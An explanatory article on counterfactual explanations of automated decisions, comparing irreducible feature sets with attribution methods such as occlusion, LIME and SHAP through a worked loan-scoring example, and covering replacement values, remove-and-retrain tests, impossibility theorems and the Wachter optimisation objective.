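# Counterfactual explanation of machine-learning decisions by changing inputs: methods, limits and rival mechanisms

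## What a counterfactual explanation says about a decision

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision states which input changes would have produced a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the usual example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and explains that the same person would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. This explanation shows that the decision depends on the applicant's income, and anyone who can rerun the bank's software with the other figure can check it. It doesn't describe how the software works. Computer scientists have since published dozens of methods for finding such explanations.

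### Models, features and decisions

A model here is a function that turns a description of a case into an output, usually a number. Developers normally fit it to past cases whose answers they know, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. The items in the description are the model's features, such as an applicant's income, a word on a web page or a patch of an image. A decision is what an organisation or its software does with the output.

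Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, distinguish a model's output from the decision it informs. For example, a credit model may estimate the probability that an applicant will default. The lender compares that estimate with a threshold, and may still lend to a risky applicant if the interest rate is high enough.

A feature can change a model's output a lot without affecting the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give an example with three yes-or-no features, A₁, A₂ and A₃, all present. The score is A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, and the system acts whenever the score is at least 1. With all three features present the score is 22, and without A₃ it drops to 2. A popular way of computing attribution scores, which measure how much each feature contributed to one output, gives A₃ the highest value, 10, and the other two 6 each. Yet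 A₃ never affects the decision, because it adds to the score only when A₁ or A₂ is present, and either of those is already enough to reach the threshold.

### A lender with a points system

Suppose a lender gives 4 points for missed payments, 1 for high debt and 1 for a short credit history, and refuses anyone with 5 points or more. An applicant with all three has 6 points, so the lender refuses her. The counterfactual approach identifies which inputs caused the refusal by examining what the lender's program would have done with a different file. "Removing" a feature here means replacing it with a value worth no points (a clean payment record, low debt or a long credit history). Keeping or removing each of the three features gives eight possible files.

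| What remains in the file | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, high debt, short history | 6 | Refuse |
| Missed payments, high debt | 5 | Refuse |
| Missed payments, short history | 5 | Refuse |
| Missed payments | 4 | Approve |
| High debt, short history | 2 | Approve |
| High debt | 1 | Approve |
| Short history | 1 | Approve |
| None of the three | 0 | Approve |

Removing missed payments alone leads to approval. Removing debt alone does not, and neither does removing the short history alone, but removing both does.

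An irreducible set is a set of features whose change alters the decision, while changing only some of them does not. The applicant's file contains exactly two: {missed payments} and {debt, short history}. Changing missed payments and debt together would also win approval, but that pair is reducible, because missed payments would have done the job without the debt. In the notation of Fernández-Loría and colleagues, let C be the decision procedure, I the applicant's file, and I′(E) the file after every feature in the set E has taken its replacement value. Then E is a counterfactual explanation if and only if

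- C(I′(E)) ≠ C(I), and
- C(I′(E′)) = C(I) for every proper subset E′ of E.

These conditions do not depend on the size of the set. The applicant's two sets have one and two members, and both correctly explain the refusal. A letter that cited only her debt and short history would be true, but it would leave out the missed payments, which supplied two thirds of her points. If the letter cited only the missed payments, it would omit the fact that she could have been approved with them still on her record.

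Attribution scores do not show which changes would alter a decision, even when someone computes them for the decision itself. Fernández-Loría and colleagues compare two systems in which two features each score 0.5. In one system, both features must change to alter the decision; in the other, changing either is enough. The scores are the same even though someone seeking a different decision would need different advice in each system.

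A yes-or-no feature has only one alternative value, but when a feature has several, "different" can mean one particular alternative or any of them. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) illustrates this with an invented program that recommends outings. On a freezing day, it recommends the cinema for a friend who likes reading. It would have recommended the mountain if she had liked skiing, but still the cinema if she had liked climbing. So "had she liked skiing, the answer would have changed" is true, but "had she not liked reading, the answer would have changed" is not guaranteed. The paper calls explanations of the form "had it been this instead" sufficient reasons and those of the form "had it not been so" necessary reasons. The freezing-day recommendation has no necessary reason, because whichever features are changed, some alternative values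 still lead to the cinema. The paper proves that no method can always return an answer, confine it to facts of the case, and guarantee that any departure from those facts changes the decision. It distinguishes five types of counterfactual explanation and finds that nearly all existing methods produce only one, a sufficient reason for an individual case.

### Where the idea came from

Research on explaining automated decisions goes back at least to MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, but the definition by removal came from online advertising. Martens and Provost studied models that sort documents by their words, first in a 2011 working paper, *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, and then in the 2014 journal version, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*. Advertisers wanted to keep their advertisements off pornographic or hateful web pages, and the models that screened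 those pages had tens of thousands of features or more, too many to read through. The journal version therefore defines an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal changes the page's class. For one page classed as adult content, the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". "Welcome" makes sense in this set because adult sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

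Wachter and colleagues started from law. They argued that the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gave people no binding right to an explanation, and that companies had reasons to keep their algorithms secret. A counterfactual explanation, they argued, could still inform people. Their ideal version follows the philosophical idea of the closest possible world, which here means changing the input values as little as possible. They considered Martens and Provost's method the closest earlier work in machine learning but thought it was specific to deleting words from documents. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, who include Provost, reply that this was a misreading and that Martens and Provost's definition covers any kind of feature once someone chooses a replacement value. Later researchers have mostly added requirements. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through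 the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) lists work on explanations that are diverse, actionable or causally consistent.

### Three questions

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time. These aims involve three questions that are easy to confuse: why the model gave this output, whether the decision was right, and what would change the outcome in the world.

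The two irreducible sets explain why the program refused the applicant, but they don't show what she can do about it. She cannot undo a missed payment, and she can lengthen her credit history only by waiting. Whether the lender should have refused her depends on things the program never computes, such as whether the missed payments happened and whether they deserve 4 points.

Causal theory gives a precise way to separate the program from the world. A structural causal model is a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on others, and an intervention sets one variable to a chosen value regardless of what normally determines it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level depends on the knob and the gas connection, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how the meat cooks depends on the flame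 and whether there is meat on the grill. To intervene on the flame, one replaces its equation with "flame = low". The meat then comes out rare while the knob stays at high, because the intervention affects only variables that depend on the flame, not those that normally determine it.

The lender's program is a very small model of this kind, with one equation that adds the points and another that compares the total with 5. Editing the debt entry in the file is an intervention on the program's input, while paying off a debt is an intervention in a person's life, where many more equations apply. For example, a second applicant has missed payments and high debt but a long credit history, which gives her 5 points. If someone edits her debt entry to "low", the total falls to 4 and the program approves her. But if she clears the debt by closing her oldest account, and this shortens the history the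 lender counts, she loses one point and gains another. Her total stays at 5 and the program refuses her again, so the explanation was correct about the program but useless to her as advice.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) builds this difference into its method. Recourse means the steps a person can take to get a better decision in future. The paper represents each step as an intervention in a structural causal model of the world, so changing one feature also changes whatever depends on it. Recourse based on ordinary counterfactual explanations generally assumes that a person can set each feature independently.

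Wachter and colleagues openly made that assumption. An accurate causal model of an applicant's life is hard to build and harder to explain to a layperson, and they thought counterfactual explanations were useful without one. One good reason they gave is that people can use an explanation to look for errors in their data. Independence is a sensible assumption there, because a clerk who mistypes a debt figure does not change the credit history. The assumption is much weaker when the explanations are used as advice, which Wachter and colleagues also recommend. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) argues that people read a counterfactual explanation as a guide to what they should do, and that this reading may be invalid with a complex model. For example, they may expect the explanation to still hold if their other features change while they follow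 it.

Rerunning a program cannot settle whether a decision was right, but it can provide relevant evidence. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, using data known to produce models biased against black students. They then asked what would have to differ for each of five students to have an average predicted grade. The explanations changed only the exam score for the three white students, but changed both the exam score and race, from black to white, for the two black students.

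So the model's treatment of those two students depended on race. The other three answers do not show that race was irrelevant for the white students, because one counterfactual explanation includes only some of the factors a decision depends on, just as {missed payments} leaves out debt. Wachter and colleagues point out that dependence on race does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination, since the law sometimes accepts a justification.

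A test of dependence alone can also miss a wrong. American discrimination law often compares a person with someone "similarly situated" who differs in a protected attribute such as race. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* interprets the principle behind this test as a counterfactual: would the person have fared differently if only that attribute had changed? The points system passes because race is not one of its inputs. But if short credit histories are more common in one group, whose members repay as reliably as everyone else, the lender will turn away good borrowers from that group more often. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual studies of discrimination miss unjustified disparities in formally race-blind decisions because they estimate the effect of race on decisions. They propose measuring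 whether similarly qualified people fare differently, whatever information the decision-maker used.

### Running the decision again

Investigators who ask only why a program gave its output have an advantage over most people who study causes, because they can run the program again with a changed input. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, used the term "fundamental problem of causal inference" for the fact that nobody can observe the same unit both with and without a treatment. If a child spends a year on a new arithmetic course, nobody can observe the score she would have got after spending that year on the old one. Holland points out that flicking a light switch shows its effect only if the result does not depend on when one tries and an earlier trial does not affect a later one. For example, flicking the switch once proves little if the light has been flickering all evening.

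A stored program can come close to meeting both assumptions. If the lender has kept the version that made the decision, an investigator can enter the applicant's file, reproduce the refusal, change one entry and run the program again, and the first run will not affect the second. If the output varies at random, one pair of runs is not enough, and the investigator has to compare how often each version of the file leads to refusal. Fernández-Loría and colleagues likewise call the causes of computer decisions easier to understand than those of natural phenomena, but they add that we may learn nothing from the result about causes outside the computer.

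A loan officer who refused the applicant three years ago cannot be tested this way. The officer may remember the case, may have changed standards since, and may now want to defend the refusal, so a decision on an altered file today may differ from the one the officer would have made then. That has to be inferred from other cases or from testimony.

Yet someone who can rerun a program on any inputs may still not learn its mechanism. Suppose a second lender's program uses no points and simply refuses anyone with missed payments who also has either high debt or a short history. It returns the same answer as the first program for all eight files in the table and has the same two irreducible sets for the same applicant, so no one can tell the two programs apart by changing these three inputs. They are rival mechanisms, meaning different accounts of how the decision came about that both fit all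 the evidence so far. The difference would matter if someone altered the system. If the first lender lowered its threshold from 5 points to 4, it would start refusing people whose only fault was missed payments. The second lender could not make the same change because its program has no threshold.

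## Masking and removing inputs

The lender's program has only three features, so eight runs are enough to test every version of the applicant's file. With thirty yes-or-no features, there would be more than a billion versions. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a model with 10,822 features to predict whether people are over 50 from the pages they have "Liked" on Facebook. Nobody can run every version of such an input, so researchers either search for the sets of features that alter the decision or run a sample of versions and condense the results into attribution scores.

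### Searching for irreducible sets

Martens and Provost devised a search for documents, and Fernández-Loría and colleagues extended it to features of any kind. It works on any decision that depends on a score. The search first switches each feature to its replacement value, one at a time, and records the new score. It then continues from the set of changes that has lowered the score most. If that set has not altered the decision, the search tries adding each remaining feature to it. If it has, the search checks the smaller sets inside it, in case some changes were unnecessary, and records the smallest that still changes the decision. It skips any set that contains an explanation it has already found, and stops after 30 rounds. The search chooses only which features to change, whereas optimised counterfactuals also calculate how far each value has to move.

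For the refused applicant, removing missed payments leaves 2 points, while removing either debt or the short history leaves 5. The search therefore starts with missed payments. Removing them leads to approval, so {missed payments} is the first explanation. Next comes debt, whose removal still leads to refusal. Removing missed payments as well would only repeat a known explanation, so the search removes the short history instead. That leaves 4 points, which leads to approval. Since neither removal is enough alone, {debt, short history} is the second explanation. The search has used five of the eight files.

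Following the score is only a rule of thumb. If two features lower the score only when both change, neither will look promising on its own, so in a large model the search may run out of rounds before it tries them together.

The smallest set may also be a poor one to report. Suppose a system warns a man that he is at high risk of a heart attack. He might not have been warned if he were not male, but he can't act on that. Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore let the user assign a cost to changing each feature, and the search favours changes that lower the score most per unit of cost. With an infinite cost on sex, it would look for a combination of lower-cost changes, such as changes to several daily habits.

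### Occlusion, learned masks, LIME and SHAP

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, compared 26 methods that remove features and measure the effect. They traced the idea to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", a way of looking for causes by comparing a case with another that lacks one circumstance. The methods look very different, but each can be described by how it removes features, which output it measures and how it summarises the results.

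Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced for image models in 2014, is the simplest masking method. An investigator sets one patch of the image to zero, runs the model again and records how far the output falls. If u(S) is the output when only the features in S keep their own values, and D is the set of all features, then the score of patch i is u(D) − u(D without i). This takes one extra run per patch. But if a model can recognise a dog from either its head or its tail, covering one of them changes the output little, so both get low scores.

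Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 method looks for a whole region at once. It finds the set S that minimises u(D without S) + λ|S|, where |S| is the size of the region and λ sets the penalty on size. The result is a small region whose removal lowers the output a lot. The method removes pixels by blurring them. There are too many regions to try each one, so it allows pixels to be partly removed and gradually adjusts a mask of values between 0 and 1 that sets how much each pixel is blurred.

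LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes many copies of the input with different features removed and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula that approximates the model's output as a constant plus a fixed amount for each feature still present. These amounts are the attribution scores. LIME normally gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and it penalizes the scores so that many become zero, which keeps the explanation short.

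SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee (2017), takes its summary from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Here the features are the members and the model's output is the proceeds. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = (1/d) × Σ [u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)] / (d−1 choose |S|),

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. One gets the same number by starting with all features removed, restoring them one at a time in every possible order, and averaging the change in output when feature i comes back. The values always add up to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none. A feature that never changes the output gets zero, and two features that always make the same difference get the same value. Shapley values are the only scores that have these properties and also add up correctly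 when someone adds two games together. Computing them exactly takes every subset of features, so in practice SHAP usually estimates them from a sample.

Covert and colleagues also show that these summaries are closely related. LIME's linear fit returns exactly the Shapley values with one weighting of the altered copies and no penalty, and it returns the occlusion scores with another weighting.

### One refusal and four summaries

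The refused applicant's case shows how much the choice of summary matters. In the table below, removed features are again worth no points, and the output is the decision, coded 1 for refusal and 0 for approval.

| Summary | Missed payments | High debt | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME's linear fit, all eight files weighted equally | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

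The three features can be restored to an empty file in six orders, and a feature's Shapley value is the fraction of those orders in which restoring it changes the decision to refusal. Missed payments do this whenever they come second or third, which happens in four orders. Debt does it only in the order missed payments, debt, history, and the short history only in the order missed payments, history, debt. So the values are 4/6 for missed payments and 1/6 each for debt and the short history. A learned mask would return no numbers, only {missed payments}, the smallest set of features whose removal changes the decision to approval.

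Occlusion and the mask both miss the other irreducible set, {debt, short history}. The linear fit and the Shapley values give debt and the short history some credit, but a reader couldn't tell from two scores of 1/6 that changing both inputs would be enough. The linear fit also gets some files wrong. It puts a file with only missed payments at 1/2, halfway between the two decisions, although the lender would approve it.

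Suppose another lender uses the same points but refuses anyone with 2 or more. For the same applicant, the Shapley values of the refusal are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. But neither change that would have satisfied the first lender works here, because removing missed payments leaves 2 points, and removing debt and the short history leaves 4. She has to change missed payments together with one of the other two, so the irreducible sets are {missed payments, debt} and {missed payments, short history}.

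A feature can even have a Shapley value of zero and still change the decision by itself. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a system in which restoring a certain feature switches the decision on in two of the six orders in which the features can be restored, switches it off in two others and has no effect in the remaining two, so its average effect is zero. Yet removing only this feature reverses the decision.

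Attribution scores have the advantage of summarizing a great many removals. Covert and colleagues argue that a single counterfactual is easy to understand but shows little about how the model depends on each feature, and that it would take many counterfactuals to show this fully. Their argument is fair for a data scientist who wants an overview of a model, but much weaker for someone who has been refused a loan and wants to know why.

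### Importance weights on real loans

Fernández-Loría and colleagues checked whether such differences appear outside constructed examples. They took 71,938 three-year loans at 13% interest from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform, and used 70% of the loans to train a twelve-feature model to predict default. They then simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose estimated risk exceeds 23%. For refused applications, they computed SHAP scores for the decision itself and listed the irreducible sets, using the average as the replacement value.

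SHAP ranked the loan amount first for all four refusals examined in detail. One of these applicants had asked for $28,000, which is $16,122 above the average loan. An average loan amount would have reversed this refusal by itself, but there were five other explanations, each combining a below-average income with something else, such as a short credit history. SHAP ranked the same features as most important for another of the four refusals. That refusal had fifteen explanations, and the loan amount was the only one the two refusals shared.

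The clearest test treated only the loan amount and income as things this second applicant could change. Each got a SHAP score of 0.5, and changing either would have won approval. Lowering the lender's threshold by 2.5 percentage points made it stricter, so the applicant then needed to change both, but both scores were still 0.5.

The lender is simulated and the paper examines only four applications closely, so it doesn't show how often attribution scores would mislead real borrowers. But the problem arose with an ordinary logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model that lenders use, so it isn't limited to complex models.

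### What to put in place of a removed feature

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so every method described so far puts a replacement value in its place. In the lender's points system, "no points" is an obvious choice, but there is no obvious equivalent for a photograph or an income. The choice of replacement determines which question the explanation answers.

| Replacement | What the comparison measures | What can go wrong |
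|---|---|---|
| Zero, grey or another fixed value | The difference from that particular value | The value may mean something to the model: an income of zero is not an unknown income |
| Blur | The effect of losing fine detail | Large smooth objects, such as mountains, survive |
| The average | The difference from an average case | The average may not fit the rest of the input |
| Values drawn from other cases at random | The average difference from the population | Some combinations never occur in reality |
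| Values drawn from cases that share the remaining features | The effect of not knowing the feature | Nobody knows the right distribution, so someone has to estimate it |

Covert and colleagues give a mathematical argument for drawing values from cases that share the remaining features. If a model's output estimates a probability, then its output with some features missing should also estimate a probability, and the two should be consistent under the laws of probability. They prove that, for a given distribution of cases, the only way to achieve this is to average the output over the values the missing features take among cases that match on the rest. Filling in the average value approximates this only if the features are independent and the model is linear, which is rarely true of the models people want explained.

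This kind of averaging can also credit a feature the model never uses, if that feature is correlated with one it does use. This is one reason researchers still dispute which version of the Shapley value to prefer. Covert and colleagues themselves suggest that other ways of removing features may suit people who want to know how the model calculates its output.

The choice of replacement values changed the explanations for the Lending Club loans. Fernández-Loría and colleagues repeated their analysis with values predicted from each applicant's other features, using approved applicants as the reference. The $28,000 loan was $16,122 above average but only $123 above the predicted amount. The same applicant's income was $9,065 below average but $32,568 below the predicted income. The six explanations were reduced to one, low income, and the loan amount no longer appeared in the explanations of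 any of the four refusals.

They read this as a sign that similar applicants had asked for similar amounts. But the reason is probably that the monthly instalment was one of the features used for the prediction. When every loan has the same interest rate and length, the instalment practically determines the amount.

The same connection causes a problem for the simpler method, which replaces the loan amount with the average but leaves the instalment at the level for a $28,000 loan. No real application could look like that. The file is an off-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything the model was trained on. The model will still produce a number for it, but it had no training examples from which to learn what that number should be.

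### Retraining after removal

The usual way to check attribution scores is to remove the highest-scoring features and measure how much the model's performance drops. Off-distribution inputs also undermine this check, because a steep drop could mean either that the scores picked out the right features or that the model was never trained on images with patches greyed out.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called remove-and-retrain to separate the two. They used an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour, and trained new models from scratch on the altered images. The new models have seen grey holes throughout training, so if they do badly, the likely reason is that the missing pixels carried information. They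 used three large collections of photographs and trained five models for each combination of method and percentage. As controls, they also removed random pixels and pixels that a simple edge detector picked out.

The original model classified 76.68% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In the random control, which replaced 90% of pixels at random, accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining and to 63.53% with it. Most of the information was evidently still there, and most of the drop without retraining came from testing the model on a kind of image it hadn't been trained on.

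Hooker and colleagues tested three basic attribution methods that use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. All three seemed to work without retraining, but after retraining, removing the pixels they ranked highest did less damage than removing pixels at random. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random.

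A small artificial example showed that the older check, which removes features without retraining the model, can make a bad ranking look good. Only four of the sixteen features carried information, and the experimenters deliberately ranked those four last. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as they removed the useless features. With retraining, it stayed level until they began removing the informative ones.

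Hooker and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied their test to DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed, so DeepSHAP's top-ranked pixels were mostly dispensable. A later form of Fong and Vedaldi's learned masks was among the best methods.

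Remove-and-retrain takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs, three for each of eight methods at each of five percentages, and did not repeat this on ImageNet because it would have taken too much computation. A deeper limitation, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained model is not the model whose scores they were testing. If the same information sits in two places, a new model can learn to use whichever place is left, even if the old model relied entirely on the other. So the test can help someone choose an attribution method, but a refused applicant can't use it to check whether the scores for her own refusal are right.

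The test also seems to favour smooth or blurry maps of important pixels. In the 2021 experiments on CIFAR-10, the researchers suspected that two methods had won because their maps were smooth. When they smoothed the map from their own method, its result rose to match. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps, both in this test and in a variant called ROAD. A plausible reason is that a blurry map removes whole areas, while a speckled one leaves neighbouring pixels that a new model can use to infer what is missing. A good result may therefore depend as much on the shape of the removed areas as on which pixels the original model used. A revised version of the paper, covering research up to 2025, reports that researchers were still using remove-and-retrain to compare methods that year.

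### Training on incomplete inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought that Hooker and colleagues had not quite identified the problem. If a particular model changes its answer when someone removes a word, the removal caused the change, even if a different model, trained on such inputs, might have answered differently.

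Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. For example, a model might learn to rate single words as positive or negative, and an investigator might explain a rating by replacing the word with a marker that stands for a hidden word. Because the model never saw the marker in training, its rating of the marker depends largely on the random numbers it started from and on its designers' settings, and every explanation compares the real word's rating with that arbitrary one.

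As a remedy, they propose including incomplete inputs in training. For every training example, they added a copy with the same correct answer but most of its words removed at random, which doubled the number of inputs in each batch. Across six text-classification tasks, this lowered accuracy on normal inputs by an average of 0.7 percentage points. When they then removed words at random, the models' accuracy fell by up to 22.9 points less than that of ordinary models.

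The replacement method mattered a good deal for ordinary models. Of the five methods compared, replacing the words with a marker and stopping the model from attending to them worked best. Replacing words with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than using the marker. Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model and averaging the results was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best alternative.

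This last result is awkward for Covert and colleagues, who prefer an average of this kind. But the test may be unfair to their method. Hase and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the label of the original text. If the language model replaces "dull" with "thrilling" in a film review, a classifier that changes its verdict is right about the new review but is marked wrong.

Explanations scored worse on the standard measures when the models had been trained on incomplete inputs. Comprehensiveness, the fall in a model's confidence when the words an explanation names are removed, dropped by up to 24 points. Hase and colleagues take this as support for their argument, because off-distribution inputs make it easy to find a few words whose removal sends the model's confidence to an extreme. If they are right, some explanations of ordinary models that scored well did not reflect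 what those models had learned.

Training a model this way takes much less computation than retraining a new one for every attribution method, and one can then explain the model's individual decisions. But the training has to happen before the model goes into use, so it can't help explain a refusal that an ordinary model has already issued.

*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and splits the total reaction that an ordinary method would report into three parts. It takes an input and a copy with one thing changed, starts both from an uninformative state, and reveals them step by step while recording the difference between the model's two outputs. If the outputs for the complete inputs differ, earlier differences in the same direction count as "evidence" and those in the opposite direction as "contradiction". If the outputs for the complete inputs are practically the same, any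 earlier difference counts as "fragility".

Suppose, for example, that we reveal the refused applicant's file and a copy that shows low debt one input at a time, starting with missed payments, then debt, then credit history. After two steps her file has 5 points and the copy has 4, so the lender would refuse her and approve the copy. After the third step the lender would refuse both. If we reveal credit history first and missed payments last, the decisions never differ. Whether debt changes the decision therefore depends on the order in which the inputs are revealed, and debt's value of 1/6 comes entirely from an incomplete file.

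A test of the method covered 72 image models, using photographs that keep an object and change its background. Among cases with reactions of nearly the same size, the largest of the three components matched the models' independently measured behaviour 96.4% of the time, compared with 35.0% for size alone. Changing only how the pictures were revealed raised the total reaction by nearly 80%. Evidence barely changed, while fragility more than quadrupled. A large reaction to a removed feature may therefore come mostly from how the feature was removed.

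The paper acknowledges that fragility alone does not show what caused it. Off-distribution inputs may be the cause, but in the applicant's case the files are normal and the lender has enough other grounds for refusing.

### When attribution scores are no better than guessing

Better replacement values would not remove every difficulty. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a class of attribution methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can fail to answer simple questions about how a model's output would change if a feature changed a little. Integrated Gradients also did badly in the remove-and-retrain test.

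The theorem has three main conditions:

- The method is complete, which means that the scores of all the features add up to the model's output for this case minus its average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline.
- The method is linear. If the model merely adds up separate contributions from each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own contribution.
- The model comes from a rich class, one that contains functions made of straight pieces joined together in whatever way the proof needs. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

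The baseline also has to include cases outside the range of changes that the question is about, which it nearly always does.

Now someone has to decide between two possibilities, for example that the output rises with income near the applicant's present income or that it falls. They see only the attribution scores. Specificity is the chance that they accept the first possibility when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that they reject it when the second is true, in both cases for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

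specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A person who ignores the scores and tosses a coin achieves a half on both, which already reaches this limit.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one feature. Suppose a model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay from income alone. The applicant earns £30,000, and the baseline is one person who earns £60,000. Completeness fixes the score for income as the output at £30,000 minus the output at £60,000. If these outputs are 0.5 and 0.8, the score is −0.3. One model's output might rise steadily between the two incomes, while another's might fall until £35,000 and then rise sharply to 0.8 at £60,000. A small pay rise helps the applicant under the first model and hurts under the second, but the score is −0.3 for both.

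One can also produce any score by changing the model's behaviour further from £30,000 while keeping it exactly the same nearby. Linearity extends this result to models with many features, because the proof can use a model that responds only to the feature in question. A developer can also deliberately build a model to mislead tests that remove or change inputs.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. The theorem shows that the values alone could not guarantee this conclusion, though it may still be correct.

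A result about the least favourable model might not matter much if such models were rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated the average error rate for a very simple family of one-feature curves with randomly chosen coefficients. A person who used the sign of the score to judge whether the output was rising or falling would be wrong at least a quarter of the time.

They then ran experiments on ordinary neural networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and took 20 test cases per network. The two tasks were to tell whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the correct answers by changing the feature by up to 10% of its range and observing the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment.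 On the tabular data, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because they depend only on the model's behaviour near the test case. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

The image results are less worrying than the tabular results. Each feature in the images was a single pixel, and hardly anyone needs to know what happens when one pixel gets slightly brighter. But a refused applicant might want to know whether a somewhat higher income would help.

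### Querying the model directly

The same paper has a remedy for people who can state their question precisely, which is to put the question to the model. To find out whether the output is sensitive to a feature, one changes the feature at random within the range of interest, runs the model, and repeats. If the output ever moves by more than a chosen amount ε, the model is sensitive. This procedure never raises a false alarm. If the output cannot change faster than L per unit of the feature, and the range has width δ, then n runs detect a real sensitivity with a probability of at least

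1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and an output change of 0.01, each run has a 40% chance of finding the effect, so five runs find it more than 90% of the time. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features, such as ten pixels that make up a watermark, require roughly 20,000 runs.

Hase and colleagues allowed each explanation method about 1,000 runs of the model to find the few words that would keep it most confident in its answer if all the others were removed. Random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best one, beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. LIME often did better on the opposite task of finding words whose removal would lower the model's confidence. The only method that consistently beat random search was one the researchers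 had developed themselves, which starts from ten random sets and keeps swapping words as long as the result improves.

These searches have an obvious advantage over LIME because they optimise the quantity the researchers used to judge them. That is a good reason to use them if you have a definite question. The brute-force procedure has a guarantee but can waste many runs on a model with a simple structure. There are faster methods, including learned masks, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that nobody has yet proved which questions they can reliably be used to answer.

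## Searching for the smallest change that alters a decision

Working out how far a figure such as income would have had to move to change a decision is an optimisation problem, which masking with preset replacement values doesn't solve. The goal is to find the input closest to the real one that would have led to the other decision. Wachter and colleagues proposed a formula for this that many later methods adapt.

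### The objective

Let x be the real input, x′ a candidate counterfactual, f(x′) the model's output for that candidate, y′ the output the applicant wants, and d(x, x′) the distance between the two inputs. The search looks for the x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises candidates that miss the desired output y′, and the second penalises candidates that are far from the real input. The positive number λ sets the weight of the first term. If λ is very small, the total is lowest when the input is left unchanged. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to y′.

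Their distance adds up the changes in all the features, after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

In a set of reference cases, the MAD of income is the median of the distances between each person's income and the median income. Dividing each change by its feature's MAD puts pounds, years and exam marks on a common scale. It also makes a change of a given size count for less in a feature that varies a lot between people. Adding up the absolute changes tends to favour changing only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

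The search uses the same software that adjusts a neural network's weights during training, but it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input, following the slope of the output. The search can end at a candidate that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result.

### Income or savings

Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income and savings, in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone whose total reaches 100. An applicant with an income of 60 and savings of 20 is 20 short. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is 10 for income and 5 for savings, and dividing each change by its MAD gives the distance. Raising income by 20 gives a distance of 20/10 = 2, and raising savings by 20 gives 20/5 = 4. Mixtures fall in between, so raising each by 10 gives 3. Raising income alone is the smallest change, so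 the explanation is "if your income had been £80,000, you would have got the loan".

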